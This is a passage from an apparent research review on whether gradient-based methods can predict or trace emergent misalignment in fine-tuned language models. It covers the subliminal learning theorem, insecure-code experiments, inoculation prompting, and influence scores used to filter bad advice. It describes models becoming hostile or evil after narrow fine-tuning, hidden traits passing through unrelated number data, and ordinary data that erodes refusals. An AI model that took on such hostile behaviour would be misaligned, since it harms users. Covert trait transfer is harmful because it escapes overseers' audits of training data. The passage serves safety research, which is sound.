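In one set of runs, the inputs from A and B lay near two six-dimensional subspaces of an 80-dimensional space, and the number of directions the subspaces shared varied from zero to six. With 32 fine-tuning examples, the linear model's average squared change on B rose from 0.0026 with no shared directions to 0.1555 with all six shared, and the attention model's rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493. The tangent-space overlap, computed from gradients before fine-tuning, also rose with the number of shared directions.

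Another set of runs kept B centered on the same point as A but spread it out more, so that its inputs lay farther from the fine-tuning data. Spillover grew with distance. This refutes the idea that fine-tuning affects only nearby inputs, but the test is lenient, because in a linear model the same weight change alters the output more when the input is larger. The result also doesn't contradict the link that Li, Dai and colleagues found between closeness and evil answers, because they measured distance in a language model's activations, not in the raw inputs.

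Limiting how far the weights move didn't prevent spillover either. In the attention model, a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights substantially reduced the movement, but spillover remained large when overlap was high. Developers often use small learning rates or early stopping in the hope of keeping an edit local. According to the theorem, spillover also depends on the direction of the movement, which these measures don't necessarily change.

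The experiments used Adam, although the theorem assumes plain gradient descent, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on the exact optimizer, at least in models this small. None of the experiments tested a language model.

### Limits of the bound

The theorem covers squared error, not the log-probability loss that language models train on. It also requires small initial errors and few examples. Each additional example can add directions to the tangent space, and γ depends on the direction that least affects the evaluation prompts, so γ cannot rise as the dataset grows.

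The value of γ can fall very quickly. In the 1% example, subtracting one training gradient from another cancels the common component and leaves a weight change with no effect on other prompts. γ is therefore zero from the second training example onward, and the theorem guarantees nothing, although the actual shift is nearly complete after 6,000 examples. A large γ guarantees spillover, but spillover can also occur when γ is small. The theorem probably gives no guarantee for 6,000 code replies with many tokens each.

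The bound also covers only the size of the change, not its direction, so a model that becomes kinder on unrelated questions counts the same as one that becomes hostile. It may therefore fail to distinguish fine-tuning on insecure code from fine-tuning on secure code, which left GPT-4o aligned.

### The subliminal learning theorem

In subliminal learning, theory does determine the direction of change. In *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits Through Hidden Signals in Data* (first released in 2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues had a teacher model that preferred owls write lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on these lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists had nothing to do with owls.

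Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single training step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates its core. The teacher and the student begin with the same weights. The teacher takes one small gradient step on some loss L, such as one that rewards liking owls, and moves by Δ = −ε∇L. The student then takes one gradient step toward the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs, which may be unrelated to L. To first order, the student's step can't increase L, and it lowers L whenever the teacher's outputs on those inputs have changed.

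The proof uses the table J of the gradients of those outputs at the shared weights. The teacher's movement changes its outputs by JΔ, and that is the error the student must correct. With squared error and learning rate η, the student's gradient step is

student's step = η JᵀJΔ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The inner product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², a square, so it can't be negative. Because Δ points down the gradient of L, the student's step does too, at least partly.

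For example, suppose the teacher's two weights move by 0.1 and −0.3, and its output on a number prompt has the gradient (2, 1). That output changes by 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the student moves in the direction −0.1 × (2, 1), or (−0.2, −0.1). Its first weight moves the opposite way to the teacher's, but the inner product of the two movements is still positive. It is −0.02 + 0.03 = 0.01, the square of the output change.

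The shared start matters because J is used twice, first to convert the teacher's weight change into an output change, and then to convert that output change back into a weight change for the student. If the student starts from different weights, the second conversion uses its own gradients, so the product is no longer a square and can have either sign. The two models' outputs also differ for reasons unrelated to the teacher's training, and the student's step would also move it toward reducing those differences.

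*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for networks with two sets of outputs and tests it on handwritten digits. The teacher learned to classify digits with one set of outputs. The other set, called ghost outputs, was never trained on labels. The student learned only to match the teacher's ghost outputs on synthetic inputs such as random noise, yet it then classified 75% of real digits correctly. With starting weights different from the teacher's, it reached 9.5%, about chance. Freezing the layers shared by both sets of outputs also removed the effect (8.4%), while freezing only the final output layers lowered accuracy slightly, to 73%.

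The theorem shows that gradients at the starting weights, which first-order forecasts use, can link training data to behavior that seems unrelated to that data. But it applies only when the data comes from a teacher that started from the same weights as the student, so it can't by itself explain why training on insecure code makes a model hostile.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers one step from the shared weights. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee the same alignment at the weights the student reaches later, although they found that a weak alignment persisted in a digit experiment.

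It also gives no minimum size for the effect. Zhang and Chen trained small networks to recognize both digits and clothing, then made a teacher by training a copy further with the trouser and sandal labels swapped. They trained a student, starting from the original network, to match only the teacher's digit outputs. They then used a first-order approximation to calculate how much of the teacher's swap-related weight change a student could recover from those outputs. This calculation requires the teacher's weights but doesn't require training a student.

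| Type of network | Recoverable share (first-order) | Student's swap rate relative to teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | about 0 | about 0 |
| Narrow fully connected | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Simulated quantum | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The calculation ranks the three types of network correctly but underestimates how much the fully connected student acquires. In the convolutional networks, the two tasks were practically separate, so the effect, which the theorem guarantees is not negative, was effectively zero.

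In language models, the prompts given to the teacher strongly affect how much of its preference students pick up. Li, Ying and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a hidden preference for cats and trained students on its replies. The students named the cat as their favorite animal 91% of the time after training on replies to number prompts, 63% after random gibberish and 34% after medical questions, compared with 3% for the original model. The researchers attribute this to less structured inputs exercising a wider range of features. That explanation fits a difference in gradient overlap, but they didn't measure the overlap in the language model.

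The usual language-model experiments also fall outside the theorem's assumptions. The teacher often gets its trait from a system prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged, so the student has no weight change to follow. The student also usually trains with Adam, which can reverse the sign of an inner product. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested three language models and found that students acquired the trait with LoRA and Adam, but not with full fine-tuning. Plain gradient descent also failed, even when it brought the training loss about as low. They attribute gradient descent's failure to a small fraction of LoRA parameters whose very large gradients drowned out the trait's weak signal. Other researchers got plain gradient descent to work after tuning the training settings, but Blank and colleagues couldn't replicate this.

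Evidence from a single training step supports the first-order calculation. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) scored 1,000 training examples by how much more likely they were under the teacher's biased prompt than under a neutral one. They then compared these scores with the predicted and measured effects of one update on the trait. For a trait of malicious answers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores had a correlation of 0.182 with the predicted effect and 0.183 with the measured one. The two correlations nearly match, as expected if the calculation is right, but both are low, so an example's score only weakly predicts its effect at the start of training.

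Researchers disagree most about whether the teacher and student must start from the same weights. Li, Ying and colleagues call this a strict prerequisite. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that a preference for owls affects a model's choice of numbers through accidental connections in its weights, so only a model with the same connections can pick up the preference from the numbers. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas noise should have weakened it if the link depended on meaningful associations.

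But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports significant transfer in every condition it tested, including models with different initial weights. Transfer also occurred in both directions between Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B, which have different architectures. The researchers retrained two models after discovering that a published set, supposedly with different initial weights, had used the same ones. Liu and colleagues also found transfer between models, though it was much weaker than within a single model.

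These results don't contradict the theorem, under which a shared start is sufficient but not necessary for alignment. Language models trained on similar text may develop similar enough gradients for some of the signal to carry over, whereas there is no reason to expect similar gradients in two small digit networks with random ghost outputs. This explanation is plausible, but the transfer experiments don't establish it.

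### What a fixed kernel rules out

A model with fixed features can't change which examples count as similar while it trains. After any amount of gradient descent, the linearized model's output on a prompt x has changed by

f(x) − f₀(x) = Σᵢ K₀(x, xᵢ) cᵢ

where K₀ is the tangent kernel at the starting weights, the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ, and cᵢ is the accumulated correction for the error on example i. Training determines the corrections, but K₀ is settled before training begins. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes the same property for infinitely wide networks, where the kernel at the start governs each example's influence over the whole of training.

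If K₀ is zero between a prompt and every training example, no amount of training changes the model's output on that prompt. The ratio between one example's effects on two prompts also stays fixed throughout training. Suppose a step on one insecure-code example initially raises the log-odds of a hostile answer twice as much on one question as on another. At step 1,000, a step on the same example may have a smaller effect, or the opposite effect if the model has overshot its target, but the effect on the first question is still twice the effect on the second.

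A real network's features can change during training. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) compares image classifiers with their linearized versions, trained on the same tasks. Tasks that were harder for one were usually harder for the other, but the real network could be much more accurate on some tasks and much less accurate on others. Where the real networks did worse, the paper attributes this mostly to changes in the kernel during training. Those networks started from random weights, so their kernels may have changed more than a fine-tuned language model's would.

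## Does the gradient at the starting weights already point toward broad misalignment?

A linearized model can shift broadly if the gradients of its training examples overlap enough with those of unrelated answers. Two studies from 2026 measured this overlap in real language models, using insecure code as the training data. In July, Nadaf reported that the first training step already favors misaligned answers to unrelated questions. In October, Reddy and colleagues concluded that the connection appears only after fine-tuning, though the two studies' measurements conflict less than their conclusions.

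### One training step and 75 prompts

The misalignment margin requires a misaligned and an aligned answer to every question. Nadaf sampled both from three published versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. If the aligned answers had come from the original model, the margin would have partly measured a difference in writing style. Each fine-tuned model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, a judge model scored them, and Nadaf paired a clearly misaligned answer with an aligned one of similar length. The final set contains 195 pairs for 75 prompts, which include the eight questions Betley's team used and paraphrases of most of them.

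The original model strongly prefers the aligned answers, with an average margin of −79 nats. A nat is one unit of natural-log probability, so adding one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.

Nadaf computed the loss gradient on 64 insecure-code examples, kept only the signs, as Adam's first step does, and took the inner product with the gradient of each prompt's margin. Nadaf then repeated the calculation on the educational dataset, which has the same code but gives a legitimate reason for requesting it. For 52 of the 75 prompts (69%), the step on insecure code was predicted to raise the margin more than the step on educational code. In a permutation test, the probability of an average difference this large arising by chance was about 1 in 10,000 or less.

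The difference is small, though. Both steps raise the margin, and insecure code raises it only about 7% more. Across prompts, the readings for the two datasets correlate at 0.99. Nadaf could detect the gap only by comparing the two steps prompt by prompt, which cancels the effects specific to each prompt. Measured this way, the gap is half a standard deviation. It shrinks to 0.08 standard deviations if we treat the readings as two unrelated samples.

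The gap also varies by topic. Insecure code came out ahead on all five versions of the question about making a quick buck and all five versions of the one about having had enough of one's husband, but on only 5 of 13 prompts from vulnerable users and neither of the two about seeking power. These groups are too small to support conclusions about individual topics.

Nadaf also tested the secure-code dataset. The first step predicted a larger rise in the margin for insecure code than for secure code on 63 of the 75 prompts, while educational and secure code did not differ reliably. Betley's team found the same order in GPT-4o's answers, with the insecure dataset above both controls. By the end of training, insecure code had raised the margin by an average of 39.5 nats and educational code by 35.0. Measured by the margin, the first step therefore correctly predicted the direction of the shift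 and the larger rise for insecure code.

### Harmless text raises the margin too

To compare the steps on a common scale, Nadaf converted the inner products to cosines.

| Data behind the first step | Cosine with the margin gradient |
|---|---|
| Educational code | 0.0178 |
| Secure code | 0.0182 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Benign chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code with requests and replies mismatched | 0.0316 |
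| The misaligned answers themselves | 0.0721 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

A cosine of 0.02 is far larger than chance would produce, because these vectors have about ten billion entries and random directions in such a space typically have cosines within about 0.00001 of zero. Every step on real text therefore raises the margin far more than chance would. But harmless conversation raises it more than insecure code does, and scrambling the insecure dataset raises it further still. A developer who screened datasets by this measure would reject the harmless chat before the insecure code.

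The problem here may be the margin rather than the first-order calculation. In a separate experiment, Nadaf compared fine-tuning the same model on bad data from four domains with fine-tuning it on an equal amount of harmless data spread just as widely. The bad data raised the margin by 44 nats and the harmless data by 38, yet the judge rated 27% of answers as misaligned after the bad data and only 1% after the harmless data. Most fine-tuning seems to raise this margin, so a forecast that harmless chat will raise it could well be accurate but useless as a warning.

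Nadaf does not explain the common rise. In the four-domain runs, aligned answers also became more likely, but misaligned ones gained more, which suggests that fine-tuning does not simply erode the model's preference for aligned answers. The misaligned answers started far lower and so had more room to rise. This may be part of the explanation, but nobody has tested it.

This method therefore cannot identify the dangerous dataset among several candidates unless the candidates are as closely matched as the three code datasets.

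### From the first step to step 375

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model three times on insecure code and three times on educational code, and measured the margin at six checkpoints. At the checkpoints from step 20 to step 375, the end of the run, a prompt's first-step reading had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with how far its margin had moved.

Nadaf's first-step reading ranks the questions well, but mostly for reasons unrelated to insecure code. Some questions have margins that move easily whatever the training data, so the reading for one dataset predicted the movement under the other nearly as well. The correlation is about as strong as the −0.73 that Li, Dai and colleagues obtained from activation distances, although they predicted the evilness of sampled answers, which is probably harder than predicting a margin.

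Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a similar pattern in 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. A regression on each question's activations before fine-tuning explained 20 to 50% of the variation in how aligned the answers were afterwards. They also point out that the question alone cannot explain the results, because different narrow datasets produced different patterns of misalignment in the same model. Nadaf does not report whether the gap between the two first-step readings on a prompt predicts the gap between the two later movements, which would isolate the part that depends on the data.

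The long horizon also adds little difficulty to the forecast. In the insecure runs, the margin had already risen by 37.4 nats at step 20, out of a total rise of 39.5 nats, so a forecast that was right at step 20 had little further change to predict.

The correlation also doesn't show that the forecast gets the size right, because Nadaf fitted the regression slope to the results after training. Taken literally, the first-step reading for insecure code means that moving every weight by 1 would raise the margin by about 17.8 million nats on average. At the runs' learning rate of 0.00001, one full step should raise it by about 178 nats, more than four times the increase over the whole run. Part of the mismatch probably comes from LoRA, since the reading is calculated as if some ten billion weights could move independently. Curvature may account for some of the rest.

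Sampled answers match the forecast even less well, since the educational versions of the model gave more misaligned answers than the insecure-code ones. The uncertainty is large (about 0 to 15% for the worst insecure-code run and 2 to 17% for the worst educational one), so the reversal may be noise, but the answers show no sign of the predicted order.

The margins may explain why the rates were so low. A rise of 39.5 nats from −79 still leaves the average misaligned answer about 40 nats less likely than its aligned partner. The original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 samples, and a large change in log-probability raised that to only a few percent. Insecure code is also often a weak trigger in open models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that emergent misalignment occurs more often in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and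 occurrence. Nadaf's model may therefore have been a poor choice for detecting a difference in rates. In any case, the first-step reading did not predict the misalignment rate, and the method has no way to convert a margin into a rate.

### Changing the first step with a prompt

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training data that asks for the bad behavior, then remove it when they use the model. Once a user has asked for insecure code, an insecure reply is no longer evidence of a malicious author. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Inoculation Prompting* that the instruction brings the model's initial behavior closer to the training examples, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior in general.

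If the link to broad misalignment exists at the starting weights, an instruction that makes the bad replies unsurprising should weaken it immediately. When Nadaf added such an instruction, the first-step reading fell by 1.6 million nats per unit step, somewhat more than the 1.3 million separating insecure from educational code. Scrambled text of the same length had only about a tenth of the effect, so the instruction's meaning matters, not just the extra words.

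With the framing, the training gradient's length rose from 20.0 to 22.0, while its cosine with the margin gradient fell. The first step apparently pointed less toward misalignment without becoming weaker, which is hard to explain by a weaker training signal alone. Nadaf did not train a model with the framing, so the experiment doesn't show whether a smaller first step toward misalignment leads to fewer misaligned answers.

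In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) did run the training, but on a different model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and with much more blatant data (openly evil answers). Before training, they computed the gradient with respect to the activations at layer 20 and measured its cosine similarity with an "evil" persona vector, which is the average difference between the model's activations on evil and non-evil answers. With neutral prompts, the similarity was 0.0145, meaning that training would push the activations toward evil. Inoculation prompts reduced it to 0.0023.

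The trained models followed the same order. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judge scored undefended models at 91.7 for evil and inoculated ones at 31.6. Neutral prompts left 95% of the trait in place.

The size of the gradient change did not predict the size of the benefit, though. Grant and colleagues also tested preventative steering, which adds the evil vector to the activations during training so that the weights shift less in that direction. This reversed the sign of the gradient along the vector, a much larger change than inoculation caused, but the final evil score was 33.3, about the same as with inoculation. Inoculation also still worked when they removed the gradient's component along the vector throughout training, so something other than that component must contribute to the protection.

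A low reading on ordinary prompts can also miss misalignment on other prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but a system prompt about coding brought back substantial misalignment on two of the eight questions. That experiment used follow-up training rather than inoculation, but the same problem would affect Nadaf's margin, which covers only prompts without a system message. Inoculation could lower the margin on those prompts even if the model still misbehaves when the context resembles its training data.

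### Insecure against secure code, before and after training

Reddy and colleagues tested individual training examples. They put free-form questions unrelated to coding to two models that others had fine-tuned on insecure code, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501. Anthropic's Claude 5 Opus reviewed the answers, and the team kept only the clearly misaligned ones. They then computed compressed gradients for these answers and for 12,000 coding examples from the Betley team's datasets, half insecure and half secure.

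The influence score of a coding example is its average gradient similarity to the harmful answers. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that these scores separate insecure examples from secure ones no better than chance. Reddy and colleagues repeated the calculation with the models at their starting weights, and also swapped the harmful answers between the two models.

| Model computing the gradients | Model that wrote the harmful answers | AUROC before fine-tuning | AUROC after fine-tuning |
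|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral 24B | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen 32B | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |
| Mistral 24B | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |

Reddy and colleagues interpret these results as showing that the gradient connection does not emerge until a model has become misaligned. Mistral fits that description well, since its score starts below chance and ends high.

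Qwen fits it less well. If we ignore the uncertainty from the small set of harmful answers, the sampling error of an AUROC near 0.5 is only about 0.005 with 6,000 examples on each side, so the 32-billion-parameter model's starting value of 0.552 is clearly above chance. It is still far too low to classify single examples, and fine-tuning added only another 0.052. Smaller Qwen2.5-Coder models give similar evidence at their starting weights. The AUROC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.549 at 3 billion, 0.573 at 7 billion and 0.590 at 14 billion, before dropping to 0.552 at 32 billion. Without any insecure-code training, the 14-billion model came close to the fine-tuned 32-billion model's 0.604.

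The scores after fine-tuning are also hard to interpret because the models had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones. A model makes smaller errors on examples it has learned, which changes their gradients whether or not the model is misaligned. If training has nearly converged, the gradients of the training examples also average to roughly zero, while a step on secure code would undo some of what the model learned. The high AUROC for Mistral could then mean that secure code pushes the model away from harmful answers, rather than that insecure code still pushes it toward them. Taking the same measurement on a model fine-tuned on secure code would help distinguish these explanations, but Reddy and colleagues report no such control.

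When the fine-tuned Qwen model processed Mistral's harmful answers instead of its own, secure examples scored higher than insecure ones about three quarters of the time. This also casts doubt on whether the gradients track harmfulness in general, because if they did, it should not matter much which model wrote the answers. Swapping the answers hardly changed the result for Mistral, so the result depends on the model computing the gradients as well as on the text.

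### Why the two tests seem to disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from averaging, because the gradient can carry a dependable signal about a batch even when it is nearly useless for a single example. Nadaf's first step combines 64 examples, while Reddy and colleagues score one example at a time. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.552 means that the average insecure example scores about 0.18 standard deviations above the average secure one. Averaging 64 independent examples shrinks the spread by a factor of 8, so the gap grows to about 1.5 standard deviations. A random batch of insecure code would then outscore a random batch of secure code about 85% of the time.

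Averaging works for Qwen but not for Mistral. The same arithmetic turns Mistral's 0.431 into a probability of about 8%, so averaging would make the wrong answer more certain. Either Mistral's first step does point away from broad misalignment, or the scoring method distorts the result.

The choice of code dataset probably doesn't explain why the two studies' results differ. Nadaf's main comparison, between educational and ordinary requests, uses identical code, while Reddy and colleagues compare insecure with secure replies, which could differ in ways unrelated to security. But Nadaf also compared insecure with secure code, and that gap was more consistent across prompts than the gap in the educational comparison.

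The target answers are a more likely cause. Nadaf's margin subtracts an aligned answer written by the same misaligned models, which removes much of what the two answers have in common, such as style. Reddy and colleagues use only harmful answers. If secure replies resemble Mistral's answers in tone or format, they will score higher for reasons unrelated to harm. Subtracting the similarity to Mistral's harmless answers would be an easy way to check this.

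The gradients also cover different parts of the network. Nadaf includes weights from all layers, while Reddy and colleagues use only the last four blocks. In Nadaf's model, interventions on a persona subspace at layers 18, 24 and 30 of 48 could prevent or induce misalignment. If the initial link between insecure code and harmful answers runs through those middle layers, scores from the last four blocks would miss it. After fine-tuning, however, the last four blocks do carry some signal, as Mistral's 0.865 shows.

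Finally, Nadaf uses the signs of the batch gradient, as Adam would, while Reddy and colleagues use raw gradients. Using signs gives more influence to an overlap spread thinly over billions of weights. Nadaf's version is also closer to the actual training step, even though it ignores LoRA. Running both calculations on the same Mistral model would show whether the disagreement comes from the models or the methods.

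Reddy and colleagues' scores at the starting weights point slightly in the right direction for Qwen and in the wrong direction for Mistral, so they cannot reliably distinguish a dangerous dataset from a safe one. They also cannot rank questions, because each score averages over all the harmful answers; nor did Reddy and colleagues intend them to predict a misalignment rate.

Neither test comes close to forecasting a shift that nobody thought to look for. Both used harmful answers from models that were already misaligned, and Nadaf dropped three categories of questions in advance because pilot runs had produced no misaligned answers to them. These choices make the tests more sensitive to known failures, but they require someone to have seen the failure first.

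## Can gradient scores pick out the training examples that cause the shift?

Reddy and colleagues' scores hardly separated insecure code from secure code when computed at the starting weights. A developer could still use such scores to clean a dataset if removing the highest-scoring examples makes the trained model safer, even if the scores sort some examples incorrectly. Researchers test this by removing those examples, training a new model on the rest and comparing it with one trained after random removal.

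### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, ran such a test on a related side effect. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data can make a model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, even if the data contains nothing harmful. To find the examples responsible, they used a one-step forecast computed at the starting weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

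They took ten harmful requests and paired each one with a harmful answer and with a refusal. They scored each candidate example by the similarity of its gradient to the average gradient of the harmful answers, minus its similarity to the average gradient of the refusals. The target is therefore similar to Nadaf's misalignment margin. They used only the first ten tokens of each answer, which are usually enough to tell whether the model is refusing.

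The table shows the percentage of harmful test requests the model answered after training on 100 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, two common instruction datasets. The original model answered none. After training on 100 random examples, the model answered 13.0% with Alpaca and 8.2% with Dolly.

| Dataset | Target of the score | 100 highest-scoring | 100 lowest-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Harmful answers only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
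| Alpaca | Harmful answers minus refusals | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | Harmful answers only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Dolly | Harmful answers minus refusals | 53.3% | 17.5% |

When the target included both harmful answers and refusals, fine-tuning on the top 100 Alpaca examples did as much damage as fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful ones (65.8%). Without the refusals, the ranking was reversed on both datasets. This strengthens the suspicion that Reddy and colleagues' insecure-code scores were worse because they used only harmful answers.

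Many of the top examples were lists or math problems, which contain nothing for a content filter to flag. When He and colleagues rewrote the replies in 100 random examples as lists, the rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that such examples make the model less likely to open with a refusal.

But a low score doesn't make an example safe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. The unsafe-response rate rose from 6.2% to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. They conclude that gradient direction affects how severe the damage is, but that ordinary fine-tuning can do serious damage even when the gradients don't resemble those of harmful data. Their ranking apparently compared examples only with harmful data, a method that also failed to find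 safe examples for He and colleagues. A ranking that also used refusals might have done better.

The rate also depends heavily on how developers train, and a ranking of examples can't predict that effect. In Guo and colleagues' runs, 100 Alpaca examples raised the rate to 75.4% when training updated all the weights, but lowered it to 2.4% with LoRA.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Koh and Liang brought the method from statistics to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

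Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Giving example z a little extra weight ε pulls the model away from that minimum, until the pull of the other examples balances it. The distance depends on how steeply the loss curves, which the Hessian H records. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The new balance requires

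H × (change in weights) + ε∇ℓ(z) = 0

where ℓ(z) is the loss on the example. Solving for the change in weights and multiplying by the gradient of some behavior φ gives the influence of z:

change in φ per unit of extra weight = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

Without H, this is the inner product from the one-step forecast. Including H can reverse the sign of the predicted change. Suppose the loss gradient on z is (−1, −1) and the behavior's gradient is (3, −1). Plain gradient similarity predicts a rise in the behavior, since 3 − 1 = 2. But if the loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second, upweighting z moves the first weight by only 0.1 per unit and the second by 2. The behavior then changes by 0.3 − 2 = −1.7.

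For a language model, H is far too large to compute. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) made the method practical at that scale with EK-FAC, an approximation that handles each layer separately. Dropping H and using the cosine between the two gradients takes less compute.

Influence functions normally use gradients at the final weights, so they explain a shift after fine-tuning has produced it. The target answers often come from the fine-tuned model too.

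For neural networks, the scores are also fairly accurate estimates of the effect of small changes to a trained model, but not of the effect of retraining it. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared the scores with the effect of retraining a model without one example. The two agreed well for logistic regression and poorly for neural networks. Most of the gap arose because influence functions describe an adjustment that stays close to the trained model's current weights and predictions, while retraining starts over and can produce a quite different model. Errors from the first-order approximation itself were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

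An example's effect can also change during training. In a small network that learned to classify living things, Lee and colleagues found that the example "dog" first helped the network learn "sparrow", because both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds, "dog" hindered it from learning "sparrow". Retraining without "dog" confirmed the pattern.

### Which bad advice does the most damage?

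Despite these limits, influence scores can identify training examples that contribute more than others to emergent misalignment. In the nonprofit EleutherAI's study *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice from Wang and colleagues' datasets. The share of misaligned answers to 44 mostly unrelated questions rose from under 5% to about 45%.

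They then sampled ten answers to each question from the fine-tuned model and had a judge model score them. Each answer's gradient counted positively if the answer scored above the average for its question and negatively if it scored below. The target therefore contrasts misaligned with aligned answers, as Nadaf's margin does. They compared this target with each training example's gradient at the final checkpoint. They then removed some of the examples and retrained the original model with 12 random seeds.

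| Training data | Misaligned answers (approximate) |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | 45% |
| Random 20% removed | 45% |
| Most influential 20% removed | 40% |
| Least influential 20% removed | Almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rates most harmful removed | No significant change |
| 20% that WildGuard rates least harmful removed | 47% |

WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and replies, labeled all the bad advice unsafe, so Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by its confidence. The influence scores separated the examples better than WildGuard's confidence did.

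Removing the most influential fifth of the examples still left a badly misaligned model, because the examples are largely interchangeable. Training on a random 5% of the data, about 300 examples, caused slightly more misalignment than training on the whole dataset. At this size, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which examples were chosen. A single pass over 1% of the data caused little misalignment. When the researchers repeated the examples to match the full number of training steps, the most influential 1% restored most of the effect, while the least influential 1% barely raised the rate.

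A few extreme examples could have produced all these differences, so the researchers also sorted the data by score into ten equal bins and trained a model on each. The most influential bin gave a rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points below. The rate generally rose with influence, though not at every step, so the scores are informative about ordinary examples as well as extreme ones. Some of the difference between bins reflects how well each subset teaches the narrow task. After training on the least influential 20% of the data, the model gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the full dataset.

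A method can be better at detecting bad advice but worse at choosing which examples to remove to reduce misalignment. In a dataset with equal parts good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly (AUROC 0.9998), while EK-FAC influence scores did so less accurately (0.9171). Yet removing the top 20% of examples by influence reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top 20%, even though WildGuard's selection contained more bad advice.

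Correcting for curvature with EK-FAC gave only slightly better results than the plain gradient cosine, which is much faster to compute. An example's length or loss predicted almost nothing.

The most influential examples tend to be absurd and overconfident. In one, the assistant tells a job seeker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. A typical low-influence reply recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than blatantly wrong advice. However, the two studies used different models, and some of the low-influence replies may be too mild to count as wrong in Wang and colleagues' sense. When Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate examples for wrongness, overconfidence and similar traits, the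 ratings correlated only moderately with influence and worked less well than influence scores as a filter.

The ranking also depends on the model. Paulo and colleagues scored the same data with ten Qwen and Llama models, all of which became misaligned. For automotive advice, the rankings from most pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, while different training runs of the same model reached 0.75 to 0.85. For career and educational advice, the correlation was negative for some pairs of models. Rankings from models in the same family weren't clearly more similar than rankings from models in different families. Scores from other models still helped filter OLMo's training data, but usually less than OLMo's own scores did.

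### Using a concept as the target

An influence score can mislead when its target captures more than the behavior of interest. If a hostile answer about revenge also mentions privacy law and online shopping, the gradient of its log-probability partly reflects those subjects. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the log-probability with a target based on a direction in the model's activations and keeps the rest of the influence formula. If v is the direction for "evil" and a(x) is the activations on a text x at some layer, the target is v · a(x), the strength of "evil" in the activations.

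Researchers tested Concept Influence by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to math problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They scored the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and retrained the models. For the "evil" trait in Qwen, Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on the full insecure code dataset produced an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on the subset chosen by influence scores produced a score about ten times as high.

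To see what each method responded to, Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable features. For the revenge answer, ordinary influence pointed to features for legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence pointed to features for oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

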